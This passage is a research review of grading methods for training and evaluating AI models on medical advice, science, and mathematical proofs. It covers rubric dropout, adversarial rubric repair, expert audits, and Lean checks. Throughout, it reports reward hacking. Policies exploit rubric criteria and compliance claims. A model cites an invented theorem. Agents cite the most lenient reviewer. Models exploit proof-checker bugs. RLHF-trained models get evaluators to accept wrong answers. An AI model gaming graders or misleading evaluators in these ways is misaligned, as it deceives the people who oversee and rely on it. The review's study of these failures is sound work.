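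### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout*, also from Scale AI, leaves the criteria unchanged but drops a random 30% to 50% of them from the reward at each training step. It scores all the answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Suppose two answers lead their group by the same margin, one because of a single heavily weighted criterion and the other because of six lighter ones. If each criterion independently has an even chance of being dropped, the first answer loses its whole lead half the time, and the second only once in 64 times. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer.

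The study trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to questions from other datasets. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

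Dropping criteria hardly changed the best score, but it slowed the decline that followed. In science, the policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 with none dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% was worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered the question. Most of these results come from a single training run.

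Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy can stay in the reward when the other is dropped. If the program independently drops each of two copies half the time, it drops both only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised the late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

A third approach, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ, scored 27.0 in medicine, lower than with no intervention. DR Tulu's evolving rubrics similarly favour new criteria with the widest spread of scores. These criteria give GRPO the most training signal, but they may also be the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

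### Attacking a rubric before training

Grouping and dropout work with the criteria a rubric already has. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing ones. Their method, RubricArmor, alternates between attack and repair:

1. A language model writes an answer that tries to satisfy every criterion while being bad in some specific way.
2. The grader confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
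3. A third model revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria survived.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer says Paris, so an answer that says Paris but puts it in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a criterion for the location.

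Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, counting how often the rubric gave the better answer the higher score. RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. When the attacker only described possible flaws without writing a bad answer, the figure fell to 71.7%. On one of the test suites, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average, so the improvement didn't come from longer rubrics.

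They then trained three small models on 2,000 general chat questions. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, but often by a small margin. For example, Qwen3-4B's win rate on a length-corrected chat benchmark was 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the best alternative and 40.0% before training. They call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking, because they didn't track false credit or rubric-free preferences during training. The method can find only flaws that the judge recognises, which is a bigger limitation for research questions than for simple factual ones.

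### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it changes | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger grader | Who checks the criteria | About one seventh as many false credits; final HealthBench score of 0.316 instead of 0.277 |
| Shortcut-aware regrading | What counts as evidence | Score of a model full of empty claims fell from 0.830 to 0.404 |
| Rubric Dropout | Which criteria count at each step | Late scores up 2 points in medicine and 7 in science |
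| Protocol-level rubrics | How criteria combine | Appropriateness of 36.8 instead of 26.0; 54.1 untrained |
| RubricArmor | What the criteria ask for | Better answer scored higher in 77.1% of pairs instead of 74.0% |

The studies used different questions, models and judges, so their effect sizes aren't comparable. Stronger graders and regrading address false credit, while protocol-level rubrics and RubricArmor mainly address rubrics that reward the wrong things. With Rubric Dropout, exploiting any single weakness earns reward less reliably, but its tests scored answers only against rubrics, so they don't show whether it helps with missing criteria.

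The repairs act at different points, so a developer could combine them. The first two could be the stronger grader, which had the clearest effect on false credit, and an instruction to ignore claims of compliance, which adds almost no overhead. None of these studies tested such a combination.

### How well the panels match people

All these results depend on language models judging other language models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, who had judged about 3,200 criteria per subject on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The agreement scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and is 100 for perfect agreement.

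| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The three panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

Mahmoud and colleagues say that the panel's scores are in the range of agreement between human experts. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the new credits from GPT-OSS-120B, but some of those rejections may have been mistakes, because GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts just as well as the panel members did. The case against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because the HealthBench scores also fell, although another language model, GPT-4.1, gave those scores.

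GPT-4o-mini was only 4 to 6 points worse than the others on this test, but it gave seven times as many false credits in training. Again, a test on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted what happened in training.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Its agreement with physicians on HealthBench was 0.62 on a similar measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on criteria about complex responses (0.45, compared with 0.57 for physicians), which is a concern because rubric training produces long, complicated answers. Neither study had physicians compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's.

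### From medical advice to research questions

Medical advice may be an especially bad case, because people who ask about a baby's fever need one clear decision and extra material can hide it. A literature synthesis, by contrast, calls for breadth. On ResearchQA's scholarly questions, protocol-level rubrics scored slightly worse than the weighted sum, with 61.1 against 62.9 for the smaller model and 64.9 against 65.8 for the larger one.

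The clinical study also trained policies on science, general dialogue and creative writing. In each domain, two judge models compared answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Domain | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained | GPT-5.6-luna preferred untrained |
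|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0% | 1.4% |

In science, one judge almost always preferred the trained policy and the other almost always preferred the untrained model, so a rubric-free comparison by a single model is weak evidence about scientific answers. The Scale AI study also found less damage in science. With the strong grader, the overall rating fell by 0.31 points there and 0.95 in medicine.

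One reason is that the science criteria are harder to satisfy with superficial answers. Many ask for a derivation, and naming the right concept left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 edited answers. The policy could still earn points by adding correct but unrequested material, but it had to supply real content.

Criteria for research plans may be closer to the medical ones. A plan can satisfy "includes samples without hydrogen" with a single phrase, whether or not the rest of the experiment makes sense. The human evidence is more encouraging, though, because experts in the study by Goel and colleagues mostly preferred the trained model's plans. The 750-word limit in that training also kept the policy from gaining by simply adding more material.

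The shorter length limit in the clinical study didn't help, but it was much looser than the limit on plans. It cut the answers by 42%, which would still leave them more than twice as long as the untrained model's. No one has tested whether a tight limit would keep medical answers from getting worse, or whether plans without one would get worse in the same way.

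## Grading answers to open problems

Somebody can usually write down what a good contest proof or research plan contains, but nobody can do this for an open problem. Most attempts at open problems also fail, and this alone makes a grader's acceptance much weaker evidence that an answer is correct, even if the grader judges each answer as well as it did on easier problems.

### What an acceptance is worth

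Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and grades 1,000 answers.

| Correct answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

In the last row, only 2% of the answers are correct, and the grader accepts 18 of the 20 correct answers and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. When the grader accepts an answer, the odds that it is correct are multiplied by 18 (90% divided by 5%), whatever the odds were before. Even odds become 18 to 1, but odds of 1 to 49 become only 18 to 49. For 95% of the accepted answers in the last row to be correct, the grader would have to accept about one wrong answer in a thousand instead of one in twenty.

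In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three inexpensive models graded the 435 contest proofs in ProofBench without marking schemes. Experts had passed 22% of all the proofs and 79% of those that a majority of the models accepted. Experts had passed 89% of the proofs that all three models accepted, but requiring a unanimous vote missed 41% of the good proofs. These results imply that the models accepted about 6% of bad proofs by majority vote and 2% by unanimous vote. If the same rates held on problems where 2% of the answers are correct, only about 21% of the answers accepted by majority vote would be correct, and about 37% of those accepted unanimously.

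The same rates probably wouldn't hold for open problems. On ProofBench, when o3 graded problems it could barely solve itself, it gave higher marks without supporting documents than with them, and a grader almost certainly can't solve an open problem. A policy trained on such verdicts would mostly learn from wrong answers.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe testing Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, on the 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025. The agent's own verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary prose, passed 212 answers, which mathematicians then checked.

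| Experts' verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Correct and on the intended question, but already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct, on the intended question and apparently new | 4 |
| Too ambiguous to mark, for example because the question is open-ended | 12 |

Of the 200 answers with a definite verdict, 31.5% were technically correct and 6.5% answered the intended question. Assuming one answer per problem, the verifier passed more than a fifth of the wrong answers, several times the 5% in the example above.

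Even a perfect checker of logic would have passed the 50 misdirected answers. The agent hadn't seen the conventions on Bloom's site, so it often gave a technical term a different but legitimate meaning, which made many of the problems trivial. For problem 75, Erdős's own paper had misstated the question. The agent solved that version, and the team learned only from outside experts that it wasn't the intended one.

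The experts didn't always agree either. Of the five mathematicians who marked the first answer to problem 1051, four accepted it and one rejected it because an important step rested on "standard comparison theorems" with no further detail. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published a proof from another run.

*QED* (2026), which describes another system for research problems, reports a far better result than the Erdős one. Its verifier, running on GPT-5.5, accepted only 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the project's expert collaborators accepted all 17. The error rate could still be sizeable, since 17 correct proofs out of 17 would occur about 5% of the time even if 16% of accepted proofs were wrong. The verifier was much stricter than in the Erdős work, and the 214 candidates came from just 18 projects, each with an expert who could explain what the question meant.

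### Proofs that skip the hardest step

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on questions that the mathematicians have answered in their own work but whose proofs they have not yet published. The questions are new to the models, yet referees can compare each attempt with a proof that works.

In the first round in February 2026, publicly available models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, and two of the proofs held up, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI also ran an unreleased model and, after consulting experts, said that at least six of its ten proofs were probably correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to a possible gap in at least one of the six.

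The organisers ran the second round themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that 30 specialists refereed 39 solutions by four systems without knowing which system wrote each one. Seven of the ten problems got at least one solution that needed at most minor revisions. Referees found the approach in one of these solutions new and impressive.

The referees repeatedly found that weaker solutions worked through routine parts in meticulous detail but hurried past the hardest step, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that doesn't contain the claimed result. Problem 4, on how maps between four-dimensional boxes can stretch areas, produced an extreme case. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented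 one is essentially the problem itself. A grader that checks each deduction but not the references would find nothing wrong.

The third round, in October 2026, used negative marks so that a wrong answer would score lower than no answer. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for no answer, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), ProofCouncil, which combines several commercial models, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Siege, a proof-writing procedure from Anthropic that runs on Claude Opus 5.5, gave no answer to five problems and solved three of the other five. Its internal checks therefore passed two answers that the referees didn't accept.

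A base rate of nine correct answers in ten is very high, so an answer that the grader accepts is probably correct. But First Proof (2026) uses problems that people had already solved in at most 12 pages. Nobody knows whether an open problem has a proof that short, so success rates are likely to be much higher on First Proof than on open problems.

### What OpenAI checked before publishing

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written mostly by an unreleased model, that group into 372 sets of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, which is about one set for every eleven problems. Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI had left out the number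 of problems attempted when it published ten results from an early version of Astra in August.

About 42% of the main results have a computer-checked Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, and the first errors surfaced within a day. The company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, and it revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, says that outside experts spotted the error behind the withdrawals.

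These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true share may be higher because few people had read the rest by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to have serious errors. He worries most about the proofs without Lean versions, and he wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

Some manuscripts are hard to check because they are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some as AI garbage. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee writes that a senior colleague couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. She asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one prominent result a serious hallucination. That verdict is weak evidence against the result on its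 own, because a grader that rejects nearly everything surprising will be right about most claims on famous problems but will also reject the rare correct proof.

### Research outside mathematics

Many research questions have no proof to check, so the best available judge may be someone who has already spent months on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

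The two questions were how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its previous ones. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their literature searches impressed the reviewers. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

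The reviewer of the personas paper criticised hand-picked traits, a small and poorly justified training set, a possibly circular measure, and choices that seemed to have been made after seeing the results. The other paper's reviewer mainly faulted its logic, because the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. That reviewer also saw no original contribution. Both reviewers complained that the writing made it unclear what the agents had done.

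The agents could ask another model to review their drafts, and the reviews identified many of the same faults. But the reviews listed fatal faults alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally serious. The agents ran further checks, narrowed their claims and added caveats, but neither rethought its basic approach. A rubric with equal weights would reward the same behaviour, since ten small repairs can score higher than one redesigned experiment.

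The model reviewers were also more lenient than the experts, mostly giving "weak reject" verdicts to papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. An agent that can consult several graders will tend to cite the most favorable review.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research, and they disclose this. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had most of the same problems, although that agent did find a realistic dataset. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

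### Checks that need no reference solution

The first step is to ask a grader for errors instead of a score. A finding of "no errors" is less reliable when errors are common, whereas a person can check a specific error, and once confirmed it stands however common errors are. DeepSeek used this asymmetry to label proofs for its verifier. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an error-seeking verifier that found mistakes in 11 mathematics papers that OpenAI's internal models had missed. Experts confirmed all 11.

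A grader also has to judge how serious an error is. First Proof's referees called a gap minor if they were so confident a specialist could repair it that they didn't need to see the repair, and major otherwise. Given where the bad proofs went wrong, a reader with an hour should start by checking the step that looks hardest and confirming that any theorem the answer depends on appears in the cited paper.

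The next step is to compare the statement proved with the statement asked, including the definitions. An easy proof of a famous problem suggests that the two may differ. One system in First Proof's second round tried to prove the opposite of the true answer, and another proved a weaker theorem than the one in the question. Some problems have a shared reference for the statement but not for the solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, describes Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems whose statements people have already written in Lean.

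The next step is to search for earlier solutions. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Feng and colleagues spent more effort on this search, and on working out what the problems meant, than on checking the proofs, and their count of new solutions fell from nine to four along the way. One problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, so the search has to cover the idea as well as the problem's name. This step also includes sending the result to outside specialists, which reduced Feng and colleagues' numbers further.

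Formalising a whole research proof often takes too much work, but formalising just the decisive lemma may be feasible. A computer check is well suited to catching a mistake like OpenAI's sign error, which is easy to overlook in a long calculation. It doesn't establish that the lemma is new, or that the rest of the proof uses it correctly. In fields with little Lean material, even one lemma can need a lot of groundwork.

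Finally, the task can require any partial result to be stated as a theorem, with its own hypotheses and a complete proof. In the earlier example about p² − 1, the honest half-proof becomes "8 divides p² − 1 for every odd number p", which anyone can check. The fluent answer that proves nothing yields no theorem. This is probably the most useful check for partial credit, because the grader judges whether a statement is true instead of how far an attempt got.

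### When partial progress deserves credit

A true theorem can still be worthless as progress on an open problem. The weaker theorem that a system proved for First Proof's problem 4, for example, follows from standard facts. A reasonable test for partial credit is whether the result would be worth having if nobody ever solved the rest of the problem.

Problem 3 of the same round passes this test. Each weight in a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1 is included independently with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which the included weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. The authors can prove that this holds only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, but they suspect that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil showed that it fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and that it holds for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which was already known. It also proved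 the case p = 2/k for every whole number k from 6 upwards, which adds values such as 2/7 and 2/9. The referees thought this result was new. Neither answer contains the other, and all three referees were content with minor revisions.

Another system proved only the known cases, didn't credit the people who had proved them first, and added a false conjecture. The referees rejected its answer. A grader without information about the earlier paper might have given it a good share of the marks.

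Reductions are harder to judge than special cases. On problem 4, ProofCouncil went beyond the published literature, stated that it had not proved the result, and reduced the problem to a complicated inequality. The referees gave no credit for the inequality, because nothing suggested it was true or easier to prove than the original. On problem 3, two systems relied on a comparison lemma. A slight change would turn this lemma into a form of an open conjecture, which is probably at least as hard as another conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. It is easy to replace a hard problem with a harder one, so a reduction should earn marks only if there is a reason to think the new problem is easier.

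Bounds are a better case for partial credit because they can be valuable even if the full conjecture is never proved. The Riemann hypothesis is that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, and one of OpenAI's manuscripts claims that none has real part above 7/8. If a proof of that bound survives scrutiny, it is a major result whether or not anyone ever proves the hypothesis.

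Specialists can judge whether a partial result is true, new and more than a routine consequence of known work, but they are much less able to say how close it comes to a solution. One referee of ProofCouncil's attempt on problem 4 could say that it had some of the author's ideas but not the most original one. This was possible only because the author had already solved the problem. Even the easier judgments need independent experts. When a member of the ProofCouncil team supplied one of the open problems for *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team sent the solution to three outside experts. After reading it, they judged the results new and the argument "likely" correct.

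The usual ways of scoring don't reward partial progress on open problems even when experts recognise it. In First Proof's second round, ProofCouncil's candid half-solution to problem 4 was rejected, as was the answer that rested on an invented theorem. Negative marking scores a bluff below submitting nothing, but it gives no credit for partial progress. If a wrong answer loses as many marks as a correct one gains, submitting raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half, so a policy that solves 2% of open problems does best to submit nothing. A developer who wants it to keep trying would need to let it submit a smaller theorem and have that marked on its own merits.

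## Testing whether higher scores mean more correct work

Developers usually summarize a training run by the policy's average score on a set of test problems. That average can rise by the same amount whether the policy solves many more problems or no more than before.

### What an average hides

Suppose experts mark a policy's proofs of 100 problems before training. Twenty proofs get 7 points, 60 get 1 and 20 get 0, so the average is 2.0. After training, the average is 3.0. This could happen because 50 of the 1-point proofs now get 3 points, or because 15 of the 1-point proofs are now complete and 10 of the 0-point proofs now get 1 point.

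| | Before training | 50 proofs go from 1 to 3 | 15 go from 1 to 7, and 10 from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proofs | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Proofs with partial credit | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| Points from complete proofs | 140 | 140 | 245 |
| Points from partial credit | 60 | 160 | 55 |
| Average mark | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The gain in the middle column might be real progress, if each of those 50 proofs now contains a useful lemma. But it is also the easiest kind of gain to get from a lenient grader, since graders tend to overrate incomplete proofs most. If a language model gave the marks, the last column could also mean that the policy is no better than before and the grader now gives 15 proofs a 7 when they are still worth 1. The grader's marks would look the same whether or not the policy had improved.

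Developers should report complete solutions, partial marks and false positives separately. Qu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised QED-Nano's ProofBench score by 11.6 percentage points, or 0.81 points per proof. In every 100 proofs, that gain could come from about 12 complete proofs replacing ones that scored zero, or from about 41 proofs gaining two points each. The team checked only 14 problems by hand, which is too few to show which happened.

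### A blind audit

To count false positives, a developer needs experts. A reasonable audit has four parts:

1. Use problems published after the training data for both the policy and the grader ends.
2. Collect answers to the same problems from before and after training, and mix them.
3. Draw most of the sample from answers that the grader scored highly.
4. Have experts mark the sample without knowing which version of the policy wrote an answer or what mark the grader gave it.

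The "before" answers should come from the model just before the stage under test. For QED-Nano's reinforcement learning, that is the model after imitation training. Mixing the "before" and "after" answers also means the same experts mark both versions, unlike DeepSeekMath-V2's comparison on IMO-ProofBench, where different experts marked different models.

It is hard to hide which version of a model wrote an answer. MiniMax's M2 policy, for example, came to open nearly all its proofs with the same words, so an expert could soon guess which proofs came from later in training. A program can strip out headings and stock openings, which is safer than having a language model rewrite the text. For research answers, the experts should also judge the answer as a whole without seeing the rubric, since the judges in the Scale AI study reversed their preference when they judged without it.

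Sampling from the high scores saves expert time. If the grader gives full marks to a tenth of the answers, a random sample of 100 contains only about ten full-mark answers, and the experts spend most of their time checking answers the grader already marked down. But a sample of high scores can't show whether the grader gives a 3 to work that deserves a 1, so the audit also needs a smaller sample from the middle of the scale.

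Suppose the experts find 8 flawed proofs among 100 that the grader gave full marks. The true share of flawed proofs could be quite different from 8%. A standard 95% interval for a share p in a sample of n is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. Here it comes to (0.099 ± 0.057) / 1.038, or about 4% to 15%. This is the share of high-scoring proofs that are flawed, not the false-positive rate.

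Even this wide interval can be enough to show that the grader passes more sound proofs after training. If it passes 35 of 100 proofs after training, between 30 and 34 of them are probably sound, which is more than the 20 it passed before training, even if all 20 were sound. But the sample is too small to show whether the policy has learned to fool the grader more often. If 8 of 100 high-scoring proofs were flawed before training and 16 of 100 afterwards, the interval for the increase runs from about −1 to 17 percentage points. With 300 high-scoring proofs from each version and the same rates, it would run from about 3 to 13.

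Disagreement between experts adds to the uncertainty. Ospanov and colleagues had two experts mark 50 proofs in which a language model had planted errors. The experts never differed by more than one point, but they gave the same mark only 51% of the time. Auditors of high-scoring proofs should therefore answer a simpler question, such as whether the proof is complete, and bring in a third expert when two disagree. A single reader would probably miss some false positives. If each reading takes half an hour, two experts need 200 hours in total to read 200 proofs.

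### Testing on questions with checkable answers

Another test needs no experts. If training on graded proofs or research answers also raises the policy's scores on questions that a program can check, the policy has probably learned more than how to get high scores from the grader. QED-Nano's 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is evidence of this kind.

In March 2026, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues reported a larger test from Meta and two universities in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. Their training set, the Principia Collection, has 248,748 graduate-level mathematics and physics questions written by a language model. Each answer is an equation, inequality, interval, set, matrix or piecewise function. GPT-OSS-120B answered every question eight times, and an answer became the reference if at least five attempts agreed on it.

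Final answers can be hard for an ordinary program to check. The usual program rejected a correct formula because it used the letter m where the reference used n. So Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B decide whether each final answer was equivalent to the reference. The policy got either the full reward or none, and the grader didn't assess the reasoning. The study therefore tests whether a language model can replace an answer-checking program, and checking answers is only part of grading a proof.

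They trained four small models with GRPO and then tested them on GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 AIME. The scores are percentages.

| Starting model | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 27.4 → 39.7 | 8.0 → 15.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Long-Base | 11.7 → 33.6 | 0.8 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.1 → 43.6 | 12.5 → 22.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking) | 53.7 → 57.5 | 71.9 → 81.1 |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Two of the models scored well below that before training, which suggests they often failed to give a usable answer. Part of their gain must come from learning to answer at all. The last model could already reason at length, so it is the fairest test. It gained 3.8 points on GPQA-Diamond, a result the paper leaves out of its reported range of 12 to 25 points. On the AIME it gained 9.2 points, or about three more of the contest's 30 problems.

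Aggarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base in other ways, and their results suggest where the gains came from.

| Training | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 12.5 |
| Principia questions, graded by GPT-OSS-120B | 43.6 | 22.7 |
| Principia questions, graded by a small model built to compare answers | 31.1 | 0.4 |
| Contest problems, checked by a program | 44.6 | 23.0 |
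| Synthetic questions on Principia's topics, with numerical answers | 43.5 | 27.0 |

The last two rows match or beat the Principia questions on both tests. The gains therefore probably came from practice at solving problems with a reliable right-or-wrong reward, and don't seem to have needed the harder answer format or the language-model grader. Principia training did help more on the study's own benchmark of questions with complex answers. The team also chose which version of each model to test partly by its score on other GPQA questions, which may have slightly inflated the GPQA results.

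The third row is the most useful for auditing. The small grader agreed with people on 83% of a set of difficult cases, yet the policy trained with it lost nearly all its ability to solve AIME problems. A transfer test on the AIME would have revealed the problem, but one on GPQA-Diamond would not have, because the score there still rose by 13 points. A drop on a checkable test is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but a rise is much weaker evidence that the grader is sound unless a comparison model, trained for as long on problems with checkable answers, does worse.

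In another experiment in the same paper, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small policy using a grader that compared its answers, in one version without seeing a reference. They report that the policy did better on average across five mathematics benchmarks than policies trained with an answer-checking program. The problems still had final answers, however, so the result may not carry over to proofs.

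### Formalising a sample in Lean

Transfer tests don't check the proofs themselves. More language-model reviews might not help much either. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired after a reviewer found a major error. Three further reviews by OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex found no errors in the repaired version, but OSVerify, a separate error-seeking verifier, then found one that broke the proof.

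An auditor could also take 50 proofs that the grader gave full marks, have them translated into Lean, and count how many fail. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have published this count. But several have measured how often Lean-based checks fail on sound mathematics, and their results suggest that the raw count would be misleading.

For *FATE* (2025), a set of formal algebra problems, experts examined 110 proofs by two models. People had judged the ordinary-language reasoning behind these proofs correct, but 106 of the proofs contained errors caused by a poor command of Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model judge individual steps that Lean had rejected, with similar results. When the rejection came from a problem with the Lean code, such as applying a rule in the wrong direction, the model considered the step itself sound in 77% to 93% of cases. The system in *LeanSide* (2026),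 which checks ordinary-language proofs through Lean, passed few flawed proofs, but of 56 proofs that experts considered fully correct, it marked 11 as wrong and 4 as incomplete.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out that a check can fail because the translation changed the problem, the code did not compile, or the search for a proof ran out of time. Someone therefore has to read each failure and decide whether the mathematics was wrong.

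A successful Lean formalization can also mislead. Contest theorems are true, so a Lean proof of one doesn't show that the policy's proof was correct. Whoever wrote the Lean version may have filled in a step missing from the policy's proof, as a generous grader does.

The translation may also change the claim. In the earlier example about p² − 1, suppose a proof handles only primes of the form 6k + 1, and the translator adds that condition to the Lean statement. Lean will accept the translated proof, although the original omits half the cases and can get at most 5 points under the careful scheme. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists other such changes, including dropped assumptions, reversed implications and weaker conclusions. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found such simplifications in a widely used set of formal problems, where models get full credit for proving the easier version.

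*Magenta* (2026) calls this the autoformalisation gap, and it can be large. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol translated problems into Lean and a small model proved the resulting statements. The researchers then used their own detector to flag statements that didn't match the original problem. It flagged 9.6% of the proved statements on MATH-500, a set of easier problems, and 75% on AIME 2024, where the small model had proved only 17.8% of the statements. A likely reason is that mistranslation often makes a hard problem easy, so mistranslated problems are overrepresented among those a weak prover can solve.

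A proof that Lean accepts may still be wrong. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) argues that mathematicians who publish proofs obtained from language models should supply a formal version, but notes that models have found bugs in proof checkers and used those bugs to get flawed proofs accepted.

A slower procedure could address these problems. A person first confirms that the Lean statement matches the original problem. The translator then follows the policy's proof one step at a time without adding new ideas, and a person determines whether each failure comes from the mathematics or the Lean code. Only failures caused by the mathematics count as false positives. For partial credit, the translator can formalise only the lemma that earned the points, which takes less work than formalising the whole proof.

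### Do trained models get better at convincing people?

Experts are the final authority on whether an answer is correct, so it matters whether training can make wrong answers more convincing to people as well as to language-model graders. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on a reward that approximates people's judgments.

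In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people hired online judged the answers, and 10 students judged the programs. They had three minutes per answer or ten per program. They didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after training, and they never saw the same question twice.

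Training barely changed how often the responses were correct, but people approved of them more often. The table shows how the evaluators' judgments changed.

| Task | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general-purpose reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
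| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

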